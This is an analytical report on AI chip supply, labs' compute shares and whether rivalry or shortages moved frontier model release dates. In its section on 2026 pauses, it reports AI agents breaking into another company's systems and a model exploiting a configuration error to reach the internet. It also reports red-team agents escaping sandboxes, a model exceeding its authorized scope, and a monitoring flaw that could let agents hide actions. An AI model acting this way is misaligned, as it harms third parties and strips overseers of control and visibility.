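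The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, have since come to account for a smaller share of Nvidia's data-center sales. In the quarter ending in October 2026, those sales were $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to everyone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The hyperscalers' share was therefore 56%, and the growth rates in the same report imply that it was 69% a year earlier.

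### What limited supply in 2023, and what limits it now

Packaging and memory were the scarce parts of an H100, rather than the processors themselves. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on CoWoS packaging. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand and that he expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. SK Hynix, the main supplier of the H100's memory, said in October 2023 that it had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2024.

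Each A100, H100, A800 and H800 needs both packaging and stacked memory, so their combined shipments show how fast the supply of both grew. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia shipped 152,000 of these chips in the first quarter of 2023, fewer than in any full quarter of 2022. It then shipped 274,000, 400,000 and 466,000 in the next three quarters. Although shipments tripled from the first quarter to the fourth, supply was far short of demand, so the counts measure factory output rather than how many chips the labs wanted.

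Falling prices suggest that the shortage eased during 2024. The estimated average revenue per Hopper chip fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025, even though the H200 cost more to make. By September 2024, Nvidia had cut the H100's price to $20,000–23,000, SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times. That timing roughly matches Liu's forecast, or is a little earlier, although the approach of Blackwell would also have pushed the price down.

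Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110% from a year before and more than twice the $47.5 billion it reported for all of fiscal 2024. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-center compute sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Memory appears to be the tightest input in 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that the last increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion of the total in fiscal 2028 alone. It would be unlikely to commit so much so far ahead if it expected memory to be easy to find. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%.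 More expensive memory would explain the decline, but the costs of introducing its new Rubin chips might too.

Electricity and money may also be limits, along with packaging lines and memory plants. At the start of 2026, the chips that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts, and data centers typically need about twice as much power as their chips. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would use up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so demand was still growing faster than supply.

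### How fast the world's stock of chips grew

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024. Its newer estimate is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Both figures are in use, and extending the higher one for three years gives a forecast about three times as large as extending the lower one.

The lower figure is the growth rate of the stock of all chips in existence. The higher one comes from a line fitted to the computing power sold each quarter by all the major designers. If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the two rates would be the same. But when sales jump, the stock grows more slowly than sales because it still includes the older chips.

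The higher rate, 3.3-fold, is also measured from just before the 2023 jump in sales. Nvidia's quarterly sales barely changed during 2022, from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. In 2023, the computing power sold per quarter rose roughly sixfold. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 3.3-fold rate averages one exceptional year with several years of slower growth, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

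Part of it may also be due to a change in coverage. The data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, and in their first quarter in the data these companies account for one-fourth of the computing power sold. If they had a similar share before 2024, the true rate would be closer to 3.0 than to 3.3. Epoch AI argues that the effect is minimal because these companies had a smaller share of the market in earlier years.

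For 2023, the older and newer estimates differ by more than either one's error range would suggest. In the older series, the stock of Nvidia chips grew 1.7-fold during the year, and Hopper chips made up a third of it by December. The newer counts, combined with the older series for chips from before 2022, imply growth of 2.8-fold and a Hopper share of about 60%. The newer counts are more reliable because they agree fairly well with the totals Huang gave in 2025. A forecaster using the best public data in 2024 or early 2025 would have underestimated how much the chip boom had added.

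Supply has kept growing since 2023. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more computing power than Nvidia and Google chips together added in 2022 and 2023.

### The labs' share

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI assumed a mix of chips for each year and estimated that these figures correspond to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 2023 estimate is the least certain. Any value from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts rounds to 0.2, so rounding alone could make the estimate wrong by up to a quarter.

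A lab's share of world supply depends on how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. OpenAI's share was therefore between 10% and 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a September update, added estimates for four other labs. The last column is based on 16 million H100-equivalents running.

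| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs had 38% of the world's running AI chips, or about half if installation takes two quarters. The rest went to smaller AI companies and to other uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology. Total shipments could therefore change a lot without a similar change at the labs.

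The same calculation for the end of 2023 uses the September estimate of 103,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI. The counts of Nvidia and Google chips, again with a one-quarter delay, give a world total of about 1.4 million, so OpenAI's share was 7% or 8%. From then until the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew 4.1-fold a year, while world supply grew 3.4-fold a year and OpenAI's share grew 1.2-fold a year. Nearly all of OpenAI's growth therefore came from the increase in world supply, not from its larger share.

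### From the world's chips to the largest training run

Training compute was defined earlier by the number of chips in a run. It can also be written in terms of world supply:

training compute = world stock × lab's share × fraction of the lab's chips in the run × utilization × duration

The product of the two middle fractions can be small, as it was for GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 A100s, which had a combined peak of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. All Nvidia chips together had about 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in mid-2022, according to Epoch AI. If both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, training GPT-4 took up about 1.5% of the computing power of all Nvidia chips for three months.

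The compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. If the stock grows 2.3-fold, the other factors have to supply the remaining growth of 4.5 ÷ 2.3, or about 2-fold a year. Longer runs account for much of this, since training times among the largest models grew 1.5-fold a year. The rest has to come from higher utilization or from labs putting a larger part of the world's chips into one run, and that part cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a run already takes 10% of the stock and its duration and utilization stay fixed. It can keep to the trend for as long as 10% takes to grow to 100%:

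| Yearly growth in supply | Growth left for the other factors | Time from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Nvidia's stock since 2019) | 2.0-fold | 3.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (quarterly sales since 2024) | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 3.3-fold (quarterly sales since 2022) | 1.4-fold | 7.4 years |

At the supply growth rate in the first row, the limit would be reached in 3.4 years if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in 4.2 years if it grows 4-fold, and in 3.0 years if it grows 5-fold. In practice the limit would come sooner, because no lab could obtain every chip in the world.

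The chips would also need to be in one place, or in a few well-connected ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. On both dates, that was about 3% of all the chips that had been sold by three months earlier. The largest sites have been growing about as fast as world supply, so recent growth in the biggest training runs has probably not required a rapidly rising share of that supply.

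A lab's own fleet of chips sets a closer limit. If the largest training run had grown 4- to 5-fold a year from the end of GPT-4's training until the end of 2025, a 95-day run would have needed 0.8 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74 million in total, but in 2025 it used about half of its computing power to serve users, and it also had experiments to run. A lab could have stayed on the trend only by training for longer or by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's peak speed.

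Labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on, the labs could expand only about as fast as the chip industry. Keeping up fourfold growth then would require the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

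## Company records: did rivals and chip shortages move release dates?

Rivalry moved some release dates, probably by weeks or a few months. In 2023 the chip shortage held back features and limited how many people could use a model, but there is little sign that it delayed a frontier model that year. The evidence is uneven because companies rarely publish the plans they abandon. The release dates are certain, but the originally planned dates mostly come from insiders who spoke to reporters, often anonymously and sometimes years later.

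### ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get a competing one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account in *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters feature published in Daily Sabah.

OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have kept to that plan, the rumor brought the chatbot forward by about 15 weeks. But they had only considered it, and a March launch could have slipped or moved up for other reasons. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface, so OpenAI had more than one product it could have released early.

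Reporting from closer to the event agrees on the main points. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year along with a few chatbots. Executives turned to an older model because they worried that a rival would release first and because they wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. By Roose's count, the work took 13 days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the Anthropic rumor in the Atlantic that November. The three accounts may share sources, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations.

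Hao adds in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that Anthropic had no plans for an imminent release, so OpenAI was hurrying to beat a launch that was not about to happen. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's real schedule would have missed why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did.

Rivalry, rather than new hardware or a new model, changed ChatGPT's release date. Chips ordered in mid-November would not have been running two weeks later, when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI wrote at the launch that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before.

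Court testimony also suggests that OpenAI rushed the decision to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She did not say when the board had expected a launch.

### Anthropic's first Claude

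Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). It launched Claude roughly nine to twelve months later, on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

The essay also says that Anthropic changed course because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had done much to narrow it. If this explanation is right, a launch that OpenAI rushed for fear of Anthropic helped lead Anthropic to stop holding Claude back. Anthropic never said when it would otherwise have released Claude, so nobody can measure the effect in weeks.

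Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI down, because OpenAI apparently didn't know about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms likewise find it harder to hold back when rivals can hide their progress. Waiting may also have set Anthropic back. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, though it was also a much younger company with less money.

### Google's answer

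Google presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, long before it had a chatbot product. CNBC reported that Google's leaders told staff at a December 2022 meeting that the company had to be more careful than a startup because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. It opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google had kept LaMDA mostly out of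 public hands for almost two years, but even by Gennai's account, it released Bard over its own reviewers' objections less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

The size of the shift is less clear than its direction. In October 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. It isn't clear whether he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch or after ChatGPT's. On the first reading, ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by a few months. On the second, Bard launched about when it would have anyway.

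Google ran the first Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA because, it said, the smaller model needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. The company met its date by releasing a less capable product, which a list of release dates would not show.

Rivalry also changed how Google developed models. On 20 April 2023 it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had until then competed for computing power and staff. The merged group's main project was Gemini, which Google said in May was still in training. In early December The Information reported that Google had postponed its Gemini launch events until January because the model had trouble with some non-English questions. Google still released Gemini on 6 December, but held back the largest version, Ultra, until February 2024 for more safety testing and tuning. The merger may have changed Gemini's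 release date more than any late scheduling decision did, by bringing it forward, but there is no earlier schedule for a joint model to compare with the actual dates.

### GPT-4 and the acceleration forecasts

OpenAI treated GPT-4 more cautiously than ChatGPT. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI named "racing dynamics" as a particular concern because they could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI timelines. It wrote that this concern was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch.

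Another edition of the card gives eight months instead of six. OpenAI had been preparing the deployment since early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch, so neither number fits exactly. According to a footnote in the six-month edition, some safety work began even earlier, for example on unfinished versions of the model. The difference probably comes from which work was counted.

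OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it has not said how much. Without the concern about racing, GPT-4 might have come out in late 2022, or only a few weeks earlier than it did.

Some members of the public used GPT-4 during the hold without knowing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, opened its new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4's official release. On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that they had been using a version of the model. Competition with Google led Microsoft to put GPT-4 into use before OpenAI announced it.

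OpenAI launched GPT-4 before outside testing was complete. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It found early versions ineffective at this, but it did not have access to the final version or the ability to fine-tune the model. According to the system card, a reliable judgment about the launched model would require both.

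Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

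OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators, the period they covered or the size of any effect. If one indicator was whether a competitor would release a comparable model within a year, a delay that lowered the probability from 60% to 58% would fit the published summary as well as one that lowered it to 20%. OpenAI also did not state in the system card whether the forecasters answered early enough to influence the release date.

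Most of the forecasts can never be scored, because each compares two possible launches and OpenAI carried out only one. Nobody can observe what Google or Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had waited until September 2023. The predicted direction is plausible, but delaying one model by six months would not have delayed the whole field by six months, because competitors were already training their own models.

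OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay. It did say recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement may have little effect when a new capability is easy for anyone to use. It was presumably referring to ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a research preview. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

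OpenAI spent less time on safety testing for later models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed a new round of safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet its May launch date, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts shorter tests under closer competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Competition and efficiency could both have contributed.

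### The pause letter and GPT-5

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018. They asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree to it. No major lab announced a pause in response.

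OpenAI came close to meeting the letter's central demand anyway. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and in May he told a Senate committee that it had no plans to start within the next six months. By November he was telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. If his statements were accurate, OpenAI's next flagship model would have kept to a six-month pause from March even without the letter.

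The statements do not rule out other work. Altman's answer to the Senate ruled out one training run but not progress toward it. OpenAI could give the name "GPT-5" to any model it liked, and a lab can spend months on experiments and smaller models before it starts training the one it will sell under that name. Google, meanwhile, kept training Gemini.

In 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit Musk had filed against OpenAI two years earlier, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk had disclosed that he was starting his own AI company when he signed the letter (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date of the letter. A new entrant gains from a pause that binds only the companies ahead of it, which is a reason to read its calls for a pause with care.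 This is not evidence about the motives of the thousands of other people who signed.

### What the chip shortage delayed

The most detailed account of OpenAI's chip shortage comes from Raza Habib, whose company Humanloop made tools for software developers. He and about 20 other developers met Altman in May 2023. Altman told them that OpenAI was extremely short of GPUs and that this was delaying many of its short-term plans. Habib published his notes from the meeting at the end of the month. OpenAI later had him take them down, but copies survive.

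The notes name the products concerned. Tokens, in the first row, are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Product | Altman's account in May 2023 | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with room for 32,000 tokens | OpenAI could not yet offer it widely | GPT-4 Turbo, with room for 128,000, replaced it in November 2023 |
| Fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model | Held up by a lack of GPUs | August 2023, for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
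| Image input for GPT-4 | Not for everyone until more GPUs were running; planned for 2024 | From late September 2023, in ChatGPT |

All three are features of models OpenAI had already trained. The shortage also limited dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sold to customers who committed $100,000 in advance. In mid-November 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid version, because demand exceeded capacity. It reopened subscriptions about four weeks later, and Altman thanked people for their patience while the company found more GPUs.

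The delay to image input shows how hard it is to assign a delay to one cause. Altman blamed a shortage of GPUs, while OpenAI's system card for the feature describes months of safety work, including on requests to identify people in photographs. Either the shortage or the safety work might have set the release date. Altman's remark also pointed to a release in 2024, but the feature arrived in 2023, so a forecast based on his remark would have been at least three months too late.

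In October 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had abandoned a model called Arrakis because it was less efficient than the company had hoped. Arrakis, the only OpenAI model known to have failed that year, was meant to be cheaper to run than GPT-4. The chip shortage may have encouraged the project, since scarce chips make a cheaper model more attractive, but it is not clear that more chips would have saved it.

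Later evidence connects computing power to the timing of specific models. When users asked Altman in October 2024 why the next big model was taking so long, he mentioned the models' growing complexity and hard decisions about how to divide OpenAI's computing power among many ideas. In February 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 first to its highest-paying subscribers. Altman wrote that the company was out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week. Ordinary paying subscribers got the model about a week after the first group, a short delay in access. Altman's 2024 answer suggests a longer delay, but he didn't say how long.

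Public records probably understate how much chips matter, because outsiders can see when a lab withholds a feature but not when it skips an experiment. Serving users can also take chips from research. Altman told Bloomberg in 2025 that OpenAI had borrowed computing power from its researchers to keep up with demand for its image generator. A successful launch can therefore slow the next model, and a shortage may lead a lab to train a smaller model by the same date, but a list of postponed products would not show either effect.

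### How far to trust the witnesses

Several of the people behind these decisions testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April and May 2026. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court was not asked to decide why OpenAI released a model on a particular day.

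Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes what appears to be the same episode and names the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Skipping a review could bring a release forward, but neither Harrison Dupré nor Hagey says that it did.

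Several of the dates above depend on Altman's word, so his credibility matters. Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he was "completely trustworthy" and cited board members who had accused him of dishonesty. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. His remarks about GPUs have good outside support, since TSMC's chairman described the same shortage and OpenAI turned away paying customers. He probably didn't make them for publicity either, since OpenAI wanted the notes removed. His denial that GPT-5 was in training has weaker support. It suited him at a time when critics were calling for a pause, though the model's release in August 2025 is compatible with it.

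His critics have interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Musk owned one. Khaleej Times notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Their testimony may still be true, but these interests are a reason to prefer claims that a dated message or a second witness confirms.

Witnesses can establish who gave an order, who was in the room and what they knew, but not what would have happened without the order. Someone at OpenAI could truthfully testify that the assistant was due in March 2023, but that plan might have changed before then. The people who spoke to Reuters were also recalling events from more than three years earlier, after ChatGPT had become famous and many people had told the story of its origin. A launch schedule written before the rumor reached Altman would be much better evidence, though it would show only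 what OpenAI intended.

### The memo of 2025

OpenAI declared a code red three years after Google did. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman told employees in a memo to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the company originally planned it for later in the month. If so, the release came less than three weeks early. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the memo had brought more resources to ChatGPT, which helped, but wasn't the reason for releasing the model that week. Ten days is too short to train a frontier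 model from scratch. The rival's launch could affect the last steps before release, and it delayed several other products because their staff had more urgent work.

Rivalry can have a larger effect when it changes what labs work on. Around late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic released a strong update to Claude Code in late 2025. Daily Sabah reported both examples but gave no dates for when the companies would have released their work without this competition.

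### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety. According to Axios, the company had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

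A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

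The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Any one model lost at most that much training time, since the pauses may have affected different runs and staff could use some of the time for other work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that training was still on hold.

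OpenAI also shelved a planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Unlike with ChatGPT, both the planned month and the reason for the change are known, and the reason was neither a rival nor a chip delivery.

Competition had not eased. In June, Daily Sabah described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other to the stock market, and quoted the head of a company that ranks AI models as calling their rivalry "all-out war". The danger had become more concrete since 2023, when GPT-4's system card discussed risks that might follow a launch. In 2026, OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

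Some problems may have remained after the restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes. Another such discovery could stop training again, and neither chip shipments nor competitors' launch dates would help forecasters predict when.

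## Training-run records: how long chips took to become models

The largest models came out roughly two to three years after the chips that trained them first shipped. Training took three to six months of that time, and most of the rest passed before training began. Chips shipped in 2023 could therefore contribute little to the models released that year.

### Six training runs

In the table, D marks a figure that the developer disclosed and E marks an estimate, including estimates based on leaks.

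| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Training compute (FLOP) | End of training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A100 (E) | 25,000 (E) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (E) | August 2022 (D) | 14 March 2023 |
| Inflection-2 | H100 (D) | 5,000 (D) | 1 × 10²⁵ (D) | By 22 November 2023 (D) | Announced 22 November 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU v4 (D) | 57,000–77,000 (E) | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ (E) | Unknown | 8 February 2024 |
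| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 (D) | Up to 16,384 (D) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (D) | After 18 April 2024 (D) | 23 July 2024 |
| Grok 3 | H100 (D) | 100,000 at first (D) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (E) | 3 January 2025, pre-training only (D) | 17 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably H100 (E) | Unknown | 6 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ (E) | Unknown | 27 February 2025 |

Meta is unusual in publishing enough to check its compute figure without knowing the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) for each token of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most developers publish less, even when they give the model away. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that hardware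 varied widely and was seldom disclosed.

Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 chips in several data centers, but not how many it used or for how long. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores and partial information about the hardware. Its estimate in early 2024 was reportedly 9 × 10²⁵, SemiAnalysis later showed about 7 × 10²⁵, and the highest estimates are around 10²⁶. SemiAnalysis counted 14 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 57,000, while The Information reported 77,000. A TPU v4 peaks at 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the smaller chip count would reach the lowest compute estimate in 92 days, and the larger would reach the highest in 137 days. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, so the hardware reports don't establish which compute estimate is right.

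The GPT-4.5 estimate is weaker still. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose training compute it knew. In tests on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times as much. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s by the end of 2024, so a run of that size was possible. The inferred figure also can't be used to test whether more compute makes a model better, because the method assumes that it does.

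### From first shipment to release

Nvidia was already shipping the A100 when it announced the chip on 14 May 2020, 34 months before GPT-4 came out. It was shipping the H100 by October 2022, and the lag from then was 13 months for Inflection-2, 21 for Llama 3.1 405B and 28 for Grok 3. The lag for GPT-4.5 was also 28 months if OpenAI trained it on H100s. Google had been using TPU v4 internally since 2020 and announced it in May 2021, 33 months before the public could use Gemini Ultra.

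Labs can learn to use a new chip within about a year. In Epoch AI's list of notable models by hardware, the first one trained on A100s dates from April 2021, about eleven months after shipments began. Epoch AI measures how long a chip stays useful by its "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, earlier generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. The lag between a chip's release and that of a model trained on it can therefore be anything from about one year to four, depending on which model the forecaster picks.

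For three of the runs, there are enough dates to split the lag into parts:

| Months | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipment of the chip to start of training | 24 | 15 or more | 21 |
| Training | 3 | About 3 | 5.5 |
| End of training to release | 7 | 3 or less | 1.5 |
| Total | 34 | 21 | 28 |

The GPT-4 column is based on counting back the reported 95 days of training from August 2022. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is 78 days if all 16,384 chips ran throughout. It was still training the model on 18 April 2024. Elon Musk announced on 22 July 2024 that xAI's Colossus cluster had started training, and on 3 January 2025 that Grok 3's pre-training was complete. The split for Grok 3 assumes that the July run was already training that model, which Musk did not say explicitly.

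One cause of the long wait before training is the number of chips a large run needs. By Epoch AI's shipment counts, Nvidia had delivered about 95,000 H100s to all its customers by the end of March 2023, fewer than xAI later put into the first phase of Colossus. Inflection needed 5,000, so it could finish much sooner. Another cause, in xAI's case, is that the company was founded five months after the H100 began shipping.

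Labs also use the wait to prepare. In an April 2025 video, OpenAI researcher Alex Paino said work on GPT-4.5 had begun about two years earlier, when the team knew a large new cluster was coming. The team then tested which design changes to include in the big run. If the cluster had arrived six months sooner, the model would probably not have come out six months sooner, because OpenAI might have had to start with a less tested design or leave some of the chips to other projects.

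### Installation, training and testing

Nvidia may record revenue when it sells chips to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has received them, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company then has to install the hardware. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that this took three months, and by late 2025 it was doing it "within weeks". Other buyers may be slower, because CoreWeave specializes in this work.

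Fast installation is weak evidence of a race, because owners have a reason to hurry even without a rival, since idle chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and they assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear. At that rate, leaving the cluster idle for three months would cost about $62 million, more than the $40 million they estimate for the training run's energy and lost hardware value.

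Bigger clusters have not made training much shorter. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. It calculates that xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run from 2020 in less than two hours, but xAI used Colossus for more than five months on a run about 1,500 times as large as GPT-3's.

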